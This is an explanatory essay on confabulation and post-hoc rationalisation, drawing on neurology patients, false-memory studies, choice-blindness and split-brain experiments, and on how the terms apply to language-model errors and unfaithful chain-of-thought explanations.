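# Confabulation and post-hoc rationalisation: how explanations go beyond their source evidence

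## What it means for an explanation to go beyond its evidence

Confabulation is sincerely telling a story that one's evidence does not support. Post-hoc rationalisation is explaining a choice with reasons that one came up with afterwards and that played no part in making it. Doctors first described confabulation in patients with memory disorders. Psychologists later found it in healthy people explaining their own decisions, and researchers have recently applied the word to the errors of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

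Suppose a web server starts returning errors, and the engineer on duty writes in the log, "restarted server, error gone." A week later, her report to management reads, "The error has stopped. A memory leak was found and fixed." A memory leak is a fault that makes a program hold more and more memory until it fails. The log is the source, which the explanation ought to reflect. The report is the account, the later statement that a reader can check against the source.

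The log supports the report's first sentence but not the claim that there was a leak. A restart clears the symptoms of a leak, but also those of many other faults, so the log neither establishes nor refutes the claim, which is therefore unsupported. Whether the log contradicts the word "fixed" depends on how complete it is, because a restart frees the memory without changing the faulty code. If the log lists everything the engineer did, then she repaired nothing and the log contradicts the claim, but if she writes down only the highlights, the claim is merely unsupported. Had she added that the server stayed up throughout, the log would contradict her on any reading. Research on machine-written text has long made a similar distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace it to early surveys that separated "intrinsic" errors, which contradict the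 source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add material that nobody can verify.

These verdicts don't depend on whether the leak existed. If a colleague later finds one in the code, the report is true, but the log still doesn't support it. Conversely, a report that accurately repeats a mistaken log reflects its source but misinforms its readers. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set for errors in scientific text, likewise distinguishes faithfulness (strict consistency with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world).

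### Three kinds of source

It is easy to check an account against a log because the log exists outside anybody's head. Two people can compare each claim with the same text, and the log does not change while they argue over it. The same is true of a contract, a recording or a medical chart. The check is direct, though the record may be wrong or have gaps.

A memory offers nothing comparable, because only one person has access to it and can share it only by producing another account. Investigators can compare a recollection with outside evidence of the event, but that shows only whether the recollection is true, not whether it came from memory. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, gives the example of a hypochondriac who, on little or no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did have a thyroid cancer that no doctor detected. He is right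 but is not remembering, and the same would be true of a patient who has lost his biographical memory and guesses his own age correctly.

Even the person who made a choice may have no access to the process that produced it. A shopper who takes the rightmost of several identical items, for example, cannot check what caused her to pick it. An experimenter can vary the suspected cause across many shoppers and see whether their choices change. This gives good evidence about the group but only indirect evidence about any one shopper.

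### Confabulation and its neighbours

Clinicians tend to use "confabulation" narrowly, for a false memory that a patient with brain damage or a memory disorder reports without knowing it is false. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual gives no formal definition, but Bernecker quotes it as linking the term to "the recitation of imaginary events to fill in gaps in memory". The memory researcher Dalla Barba describes confabulation as a symptom of some amnesic patients, who remember episodes that never happened or that happened at another time or place.

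Many philosophers and some cognitive scientists prefer a broad definition that requires neither brain damage nor falsity. Hirstein defines a confabulation as an ill-grounded claim by someone who does not realise that it is ill-grounded. Turner and Coltheart define it as an unsubstantiated answer to a question that the person cannot answer because the relevant information is unknown or inaccessible. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, agrees with them because someone with no access to the evidence can still be right by accident.

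Bernecker thinks both camps identify the wrong defect, at least in memory. Some genuine memories are poorly grounded and some confabulations are well justified, so grounds distinguish memory from confabulation no better than truth does. On his theory, a confabulation lacks the right causal history because the seeming memory does not depend on what the person represented in the past. The same idea applies to other sources. If the engineer would have written "memory leak" whatever her log contained, her report does not reflect the log, even where the two happen to agree.

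Confabulation in people, institutions and machines can be defined broadly as an account that goes beyond or against its source, given without intent to deceive. This definition leaves the cause open, so it can cover cases with causes as different as amnesia and office politics. Bortolotti and Cox, in *'Faultless' ignorance*, favoured definitions of this general type but found that the existing ones could not supply sufficient conditions. The definition given here has the same problem, since a copying slip meets it but few people would call that a confabulation.

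Confabulation differs from lying, honest error and bullshit in the speaker's state of mind, and the engineer's sentence about the leak could be any of the four. If she knows that there was no leak and wants credit for a repair, she is lying. If a faulty monitoring tool reported a leak and she believed it, she has made an honest error, because her explanation follows her evidence and the evidence is wrong. If she neither knows nor cares whether there was a leak, and writes whatever will close the ticket, the sentence is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes Frankfurt's contrast between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who stops using it as a reference point. Frankfurt also wrote, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not be false. The engineer confabulates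 if, a week later, she misremembers a guess as a finding and reports it in good faith.

Post-hoc rationalisation concerns reasons in particular. When asked why she restarted the server, the engineer says she suspected a leak, but she actually restarts everything out of habit. Her answer is also a confabulation if she believes it, and a lie if she knows it is false.

A third possibility is that she heard the question differently. Bortolotti separates the cases with three imagined shoppers, each of whom picks one of four identical pairs of stockings and explains that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose her pair because she thought it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose his because of where it lay on the table and does not know this, so he confabulates. Swati was also swayed by position, but she took "why?" as a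 request to justify her choice rather than report its cause, and she offered a reason that would generally be a good one. A listener who takes her answer as a causal report will still be misled about how she chose, and cannot tell this from her words, since all three shoppers gave the same answer.

### Why a convincing account is weak evidence

An account is faithful when it correctly reflects its source, and plausible when it sounds convincing. Plausibility depends on how well the account fits what the listener already believes, and the listener can judge it without seeing the source. This makes it tempting to use plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness.

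The more often unfaithful accounts sound convincing, the less a convincing account should persuade a listener that it is faithful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of faithful accounts and 90% of unfaithful ones sound convincing. A listener who starts at even odds and then hears a convincing account should raise the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The increase is small because unfaithful accounts convince almost as often as faithful ones, and there is reason to think that unfaithful accounts often do have a high rate of convincing people. Bernecker cites research in which young children told made-up stories so convincing that professional child psychologists could not distinguish them from real memories.

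People who explain their choices without access to the causes seem to give reasons that would normally be sensible. Their listeners judge the answers by the same standard, so they accept them. The true cause can sound less plausible. Bortolotti points out that "I liked the texture" is more believable than "it was on the right", even when position made the difference. In such cases, convincing explanations are, if anything, slightly more likely to be unfaithful.

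Fluent language models also deprive readers of a cue for spotting errors. Kim and colleagues look at whether a model expresses any doubt, since a wrong answer stated with confidence gives the reader no prompt to check it. They do not define machine errors by how plausible they sound, because current models are fluent by default and nearly everything they write sounds plausible.

### How a language model produces text

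A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not always select the most probable token. Drawing randomly among the likely tokens makes the writing more varied, and it also means the same question can get different answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then adjust it with human feedback to make its answers more useful, more accurate and less likely to do harm.

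Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. They generate the tokens in this chain of thought the same way they generate those in the answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But this process doesn't guarantee that the reasoning does affect it, or that the reasoning includes every other factor that influenced the answer.

The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving the text and selecting a token. These are the closest thing it has to a process behind a choice. Researchers who can run the model themselves can record all of its activations, which nobody can do for a human brain. But the activations aren't labelled with reasons, so they are still hard to interpret.

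All three kinds of source therefore have rough counterparts here. When a user asks a model to summarise a document, the source is an external record. When a user asks for a fact, the model can supply it only if training left it in some recoverable form, a little like a memory. When a user asks why the model gave a certain answer, the source is the computation that produced the answer.

### Hallucination, confabulation or neither

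In this field, "hallucination" first meant generated text that was unfaithful to a source document. It now also covers factual mistakes, ignored instructions and faulty logic. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

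Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. It makes things up, which is closer to what a confabulating patient does. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation", but only as a description of behaviour. Both patients and models fill gaps and tend towards coherence, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They also don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data. That model is misinformed, like the engineer with the faulty monitoring tool.

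Others think both words give the machine too much credit. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so "bullshit" describes its output even when it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination as one form of bullshit, alongside weasel words and misleading half-truths.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three terms. They argue that a metaphor helps only if the familiar thing is clear in itself, resembles the unfamiliar one closely enough and can be mapped onto it. "Hallucination" fits poorly because it describes perception, and a chatbot's output is language it has produced. "Confabulation" has too many meanings to clarify anything, and even if it is narrowed to false memories, it doesn't fit a chatbot, which has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate partly to make sense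 of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry saw no evidence that chatbots do this. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) objects even to "post-hoc rationalisation", on the grounds that it credits the model with too much reflection when its explanation of an earlier answer is just another run of token prediction. Sarkar's argument assumes that the later run can draw on nothing from the earlier computation, which would need to be tested experimentally.

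These objections are strong against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared word, but weaker against a definition based only on an account, its source and the absence of intent to deceive. A program can meet that definition without having a personal past or a life to make sense of.

The complaint about too many meanings is harder to answer, and the technical literature supports it. In 2024 *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserved "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random draws. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that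 persists through every equivalent phrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. By their test the wrong sotorasib answers are not confabulations, because the model sometimes gets the question right. They call that kind of error a semantic illusion. Confabulation rates reported for the same model in two papers can therefore measure different mistakes.

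## Filling gaps in memory

People remember an event by rebuilding it from the traces it left, and they fill the gaps with general knowledge of how such events go. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, describe a theory that the brain stores two traces of an event at once, one of its surface details and one of its gist. The gist tends to last longer. A man who can no longer picture a friend's birthday dinner may still know it was a birthday, and may then "remember" a cake that nobody served.

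Rebuilding a memory can fail because the traces are too weak to constrain the story, because the search retrieves a trace of another event, or because the person accepts whatever comes to mind. Theories of confabulation disagree mainly about which step fails. Much of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage.

### Two kinds of patient

Korsakoff syndrome is a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old who drank a bottle of whisky a day and whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. This was in the early 2000s, but C said that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He said that his brother had moved abroad and that they had long been out of touch, but his brother visited every week. After about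 ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He also said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, which had been true decades earlier. His general intelligence had held up fairly well, with an IQ of 90 compared with an estimated 101 before the illness.

Another common cause is a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery wall) on the anterior communicating artery, at the base of the brain. The bleeding can damage the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who, after such a bleed, walked into another patient's room and called it her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that nobody had fed her little boy yet. All her children were adults, and she got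 upset whenever anyone told her so.

In 1987 Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked ones, which a patient produces in answer to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which come without prompting. Provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory. Healthy people also distort what they recall when a memory has faded over a long delay, according to Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*.

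Schnider and colleagues studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to test some researchers' view that spontaneous confabulation was just the severe form of the provoked kind. They classed the six patients who had acted on a confabulation as spontaneous confabulators, and measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a word list. The spontaneous confabulators produced no more false words than the others. The woman with the suitcase produced none, whereas a 42-year-old with a head injury produced 37 but never confabulated in conversation. Patients who produced more false words also recalled more correct ones (the correlation was 0.76 on the delayed test), so the researchers suggest that false words are a side effect of searching a poor memory widely.

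False words on a list represent only a small part of what a patient might say under questioning. One woman in the study invented unrealistic plans for the day whenever somebody asked, but never tried to carry them out. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, later separated four forms: false items in memory tests, false statements in conversation, confabulations that patients act on, and rare, fantastical stories. Clinicians report false statements in conversation most often.

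### Do patients invent answers to cover a gap?

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that a patient who finds nothing in memory makes something up, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Some cases look like this. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also false.

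People with a general urge to fill gaps in memory should make up answers on any topic. To test for this urge, Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary questions with 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test. Three answered at most one fake question, while the other two answered seven and eight. So patients can confabulate spontaneously without this urge, although the study was too small to show that the urge never contributes.

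Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery allows a more detailed comparison. It has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 domains. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes these domains. Three concern the patient's own past, present and future: past episodes, current time and place, and personal plans. Six concern knowledge, including the patient's own biography, the meanings of words, and past and future public events. The last two contain questions that people normally can't answer, one set about personal episodes ("What did you do on March 13, 1985?") and one about facts ("Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?"). The examiner scores each answer as correct, wrong, confabulated or "I don't know". In the last two domains, "I don't know" is the correct answer.

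Confabulating patients often give that correct answer. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, regard this as refuting the gap-filling theory, because a memory gap is certain on these questions. Kopelman's results are more mixed. On the unanswerable questions about personal episodes, C scored 5 for confabulation and an earlier Korsakoff patient scored 7.5, against an average of 2.0 for healthy controls. But a frontal patient whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating also scored 5, and C scored only 1 on the unanswerable factual questions. So some patients do fill gaps in their own past, but this doesn't reliably distinguish confabulators from other patients. Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some false statements in conversation, but found no link between it and the confabulations that patients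 act on.

The battery can detect only provoked confabulation, because it consists of questions. Belli and colleagues gave it to a man with Alzheimer's disease who had been certain that his sister was stealing from his house and who still confabulated spontaneously. He answered all 165 questions correctly.

### Filtering, checking, time and wishes

Schnider attributes confabulation to a fault in a filter that operates before a person is aware of what a memory contains. Many memories that come to mind have no bearing on the present. In a healthy brain, the orbitofrontal cortex signals this within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises the memory's content at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the signal fails, an old duty feels like a current one and the patient sets off to perform it.

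The main evidence comes from a picture task that patients do twice. In the first run they watch 120 pictures and say when one repeats, which they can do by noticing that it looks familiar. Some confabulating patients score in the normal range, so they are storing new information. An hour later they see the same set again and must report only repeats within the new run. Every picture now looks familiar, and the patient has to sense whether it has already appeared in this run or only in the earlier one. The score is the rise in false alarms relative to correct detections, or hits:

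(false alarms / hits in run 2) − (false alarms / hits in run 1)

For example, a hypothetical patient who makes 30 hits in each run, and whose false alarms rise from 3 to 18, scores 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. In the 1996 study, all five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy control. The other amnesic patients did no worse than the controls.

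Later work by Schnider's group found that when patients regained this ability, they also stopped confabulating. Such patients are also slow to abandon an expectation that keeps failing. After learning which of two faces would have a target on its nose, they had more trouble than other amnesic patients switching when the target moved to the other face. This fits the case of the woman who kept looking for small children who were never there. But the picture task has worked best in groups with equally severe amnesia, and Schnider concedes that it may predict little among patients who have the same disease but differ in severity. The theory also doesn't yet explain why only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal lesion confabulate for long.

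Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa attribute confabulation to faulty searching and checking of memory. Recalling an episode often takes deliberate effort, as when someone trying to work out where they were last Tuesday first thinks of a shop, then remembers it was shut that day. Without this control, patients accept whatever comes to mind by association as a memory. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this theory in which failure can occur at an early, preconscious stage that gives a memory its feeling of rightness, or at a later stage of conscious verification.

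In the 1996 study, confabulators did no worse than other amnesic patients on tests of executive function, the planning and self-control that depend on the frontal lobes. This is evidence against a general loss of executive function as the cause of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite an experiment by Marcia Johnson and colleagues in which a confabulating patient was no worse at telling real events from imagined ones than frontal patients who did not confabulate. Difficulty telling the two apart therefore can't be enough to cause confabulation.

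That objection does not rule out a fault in the early feeling of rightness, but such a fault is hard to tell apart from a broken filter. Gilboa's group found confabulating patients who failed both the two-run task and one that required telling very similar items apart. Schnider replies that the two tasks produce electrical signals of opposite polarity in healthy people, which suggests separate processes, but accepts that both processes may have failed in some patients.

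Dalla Barba's theory starts from the observation that patients mostly talk about their habits. When asked about yesterday, patients in hospital often say that they went to work or had dinner at home as usual. Dalla Barba and La Corte put bizarre or fantastic stories at under 5% of confabulations. They propose that people have a form of awareness that places single events in their own past, present or future. They think this awareness still works in confabulators, but the fragile traces of single events are lost or inaccessible, so the patient experiences the sturdier trace of a routine as something that happened once. In one experiment, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulators, unlike other amnesic patients, mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen only once.

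Some confabulations do not describe a patient's habits. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient called MG told the radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed MG's own problems and sent him for the scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, but there was no friend, and there is no evidence that MG had ever made such a visit. For cases like this, Dalla Barba and La Corte add that the brain may supply the best available explanation of the patient's situation. This makes the theory more flexible and harder to test on the content of any one story.

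Dalla Barba and La Corte name results that would refute their account. One is confabulation in a patient who has completely lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe, and memory for events depends on it. Schnider denies that extensive damage there prevents confabulation, and cites a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched desperately for her files because she believed that a court was expecting her. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that the inflammation was only mild in her right hippocampus. Her case therefore counts against their account only if very little of that hippocampus was working.

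Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues emphasise motive. Many confabulations describe a more pleasant life than the patient's own, such as being at home with young children instead of in hospital. But some are unpleasant. One man in the 1996 study told a doctor he was deeply worried about not getting leave from military duties the next day. Wishes may help explain which false story a patient tells, but they don't explain why one amnesic patient acts on a false belief and another, with equally bad memory and just as much reason to want to be elsewhere, does not.

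The filtering theory has the best evidence of the four as an explanation of confabulations that patients act on, because its task separated those patients from others with equally severe amnesia. It explains false statements in conversation much less well, since Schnider reports that only a fairly small proportion of patients who make them have a faulty filter.

### Confronting patients with their errors

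Triviño and colleagues tried to treat confabulation by showing patients their mistakes. Their trial had 20 patients, all of whom had confabulated for at least three months. Treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, a patient learned 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs from the patient's own life, then recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist pointed out every error and showed the original material again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told patients that giving no answer was better than guessing. Ten patients started at once, and the other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list.

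The table gives average scores on tests without feedback, before and after those three weeks.

| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30.0 → 8.1 | 22.0 → 42.6 | 26.3 → 22.3 |
| Waiting | 29.9 → 35.5 | 20.9 → 22.0 | 29.5 → 19.2 |

Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. The rest had left hospital. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home.

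The trial was small, and staff assigned patients to groups in sequence, and later by where they lived, instead of at random. The therapist also knew who was in which group. Even so, natural recovery probably doesn't explain such a large drop, because the waiting patients got worse. There is little evidence that the drop lasts, since only five treated patients came back for follow-up, and the three tested at three months averaged 14.7.

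The treated patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so they did not improve by keeping quiet. Triviño and colleagues infer that the original fault was early in retrieval and that later checking was intact. That is possible, but the sessions trained attention, searching and checking together. A patient who learned to reject a false answer might also have then found the right one.

### Healthy people and the origins of their memories

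Healthy people also misjudge where their memories come from, such as whether they saw something, heard about it or imagined it. Psychologists call judging a memory's origin "source monitoring". The engineer who misremembered her guess about a memory leak as a finding made this kind of error. People judge origins partly by how a memory feels. El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020) explain in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* that a very vivid mental image is harder to tell apart from something seen. Familiarity can also mislead. After studying a list such as "travel, wagon, locomotive", healthy people often recall the word "train", which was not on it. One explanation is that the list brings "train" to mind and people later mistake that thought for a word they were shown.

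Maria Zaragoza and colleagues found that people can come to believe answers they knowingly invented. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), they showed participants a film clip and then made them answer every question about it, guessing if necessary. Some questions were about things that never happened. For example, participants had to say where a boy was bleeding after a fall, although he hadn't bled. The interviewer told participants that some of their invented answers were right and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember seeing the details the interviewer had confirmed than the others, and were more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed details unprompted.

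In *Inventing Stories* (2008), Chrobak and Zaragoza made participants invent whole episodes from a film they had watched. The participants resisted strongly, and after a week few had come to believe their inventions. After eight weeks, however, the inventions appeared in their free accounts of the film nearly half the time, probably because they forgot that they had made up the episodes sooner than they forgot the episodes themselves.

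Researchers can seldom compare a memory from outside the laboratory with a recording, but Ulric Neisser was able to do so in *John Dean's Memory* (1981). Dean, a former counsel to President Nixon, gave the Senate committee investigating Watergate a 245-page statement in June 1973 that described dozens of meetings. His recall was so detailed that some reporters called him a human tape recorder. It then emerged that Nixon had been taping the meetings, and Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of them.

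Dean testified that Nixon opened the meeting of 15 September 1972 by saying that his chief of staff had kept him posted on Dean's handling of the case, that Dean had done a good job, and that he was glad the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the men under indictment. The transcript shows that Nixon opened with none of this. Neisser thought that Dean had described the meeting as it should have gone, with praise for himself at the start, which resembles the wishful content that Fotopoulou finds in patients. Dean's account of the meeting of 21 March 1973, where he had delivered a prepared report, was more accurate. He was also right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, which mattered most to the committee. Neisser thought that Dean had merged many similar conversations and reported what they had in common as the words of one.

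For *Phantom Flashbulbs* (1992), Neisser and Nicole Harsch gave 106 Emory University students a questionnaire about how they had heard that the space shuttle Challenger had exploded. The students filled it in on the morning after the explosion in January 1986. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again. The researchers scored how well each student's two accounts matched, from 0 to 7, on details such as where the student had been and who had told them. The average score was 2.95. Eleven students scored zero and only three got full marks, yet the students' average confidence was 4.17 out of 5. Only 11 of the 44 remembered having filled in the questionnaire before.

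Nine students had originally said that they first heard the news from television, but 19 said so later. One had written that she heard it from people talking in her religion class, but later remembered watching a news flash in her dormitory room with her roommate. Most people saw the explosion on television at some point that day, so many of these students may have been remembering a real moment and mistaking it for when they first heard the news. Some months later the researchers interviewed 40 of the students and showed them what they had written in 1986. The students recognised their own handwriting, but none of those whose story had changed recovered the original memory.

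## Explaining a choice without access to its causes

People can misreport why they did something even when their memory is working well. A shopper who has just picked a pair of stockings knows which pair she chose and what the alternatives were, but she may not know what made her choose it. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people know the causes of their choices.

### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

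*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best quality pair. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with smells.

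In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

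People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories of behaviour they share with the people around them, rather than looking up a record of how they decided. A stocking's knit and sheerness seem like reasons to prefer it, but its place on a table doesn't. This judgement may feel like introspection. For instance, a man asked why he enjoyed a party may consider why people generally enjoy parties, check that none of his enemies were there,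 and answer that he liked the guests. He may well be right, but only because the usual reason happened to apply to him.

If this is how people explain themselves, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling post. The researchers varied five facts in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file said how such facts would affect them. The table shows how well the readers' and observers' reports agreed with the real effects and with each other, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

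| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers and observers were right about intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, but wrong about the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which an explanation counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

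### Patients with a divided brain

The stocking experiment provides little evidence about any one shopper's choice, because some who took the rightmost pair would have taken it anyway. Experiments on a few brain-surgery patients came closer to isolating the cause of one person's choice.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. After the operation, a picture shown on the left can therefore guide the left hand even though the patient says he saw nothing.

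In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. The patient then had to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the foot, and his left hand to a shovel, to go with the snow. The researchers asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the snow scene, but he answered at once that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

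Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that looks for reasons even where there are none. He also cites an experiment in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so always guessing "top" would be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When each hemisphere is tested alone, the right settles on "top", while the left keeps looking for a pattern and always produces theories about it.

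Later research suggests that the two hemispheres are not completely isolated from each other. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in view, and can respond with either hand. Some can also compare pictures shown on opposite sides. Information may cross through deeper connections left intact by surgery, or one hemisphere may detect small eye or face movements produced by the other. The reviewers, who come from both sides of the debate, agree that there is too little evidence to say whether such a patient has one conscious mind or two. In two experiments in *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient could combine the two sides of the visual scene deliberately but did not do so automatically, which the researchers take as a sign of a single conscious mind.

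The effects of the surgery also depend on how much of the corpus callosum is cut. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found no signs of disconnected behaviour in patients who had kept some of it, even when only a centimetre at the back remained. Only complete cuts caused widespread disruption.

The patient's story about the chicken shed requires only that the information behind his left hand's choice was unavailable when he explained it, not that he had two minds. The experiment shows how readily a person can invent an explanation when such information is missing, but healthy people's hemispheres are still connected, so it does not show that they lack similar information about their own choices.

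### Swapping the choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) at Lund University in Sweden found a way to observe healthy people explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it.

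Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of faces, and the experimenter used a conjuring trick on three of the pairs. He had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. After the participant pointed to the face she preferred, he laid both photographs face down and slid the hidden card across to her, covering the original with his sleeve. She picked up the photograph she had rejected and explained why she preferred it.

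The researchers excluded two participants who had seen how the trick worked, leaving 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even when people had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, starting with what participants thought of the experiment and ending by revealing the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed could pick out the suspect photographs. Counting every such claim, including those from people who also picked out unswapped photographs, the total was still no more than 26% of all swaps. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% had said, before learning of the trick, that they would notice such a swap.

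The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave for swapped ones. Independent raters, who did not know which reasons were which, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People did not laugh more or find themselves lost for words more often after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the reports on swapped photographs.

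Some of the reasons could not have been the real ones. One participant who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her because she had dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Most reports were too general to match to either face.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method, called choice blindness, as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Unlike the stocking experiment, it can show that a particular person's explanation is false. But it doesn't show that the person lacked access to the reasons for the original choice. She may have known them when she pointed, then lost track of which face she had picked and described the one in her hand. The similarity between the two sets of reports raises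 the suspicion that people also make up reasons for their real choices, but an honest report and an invented one can have the same tone and length.

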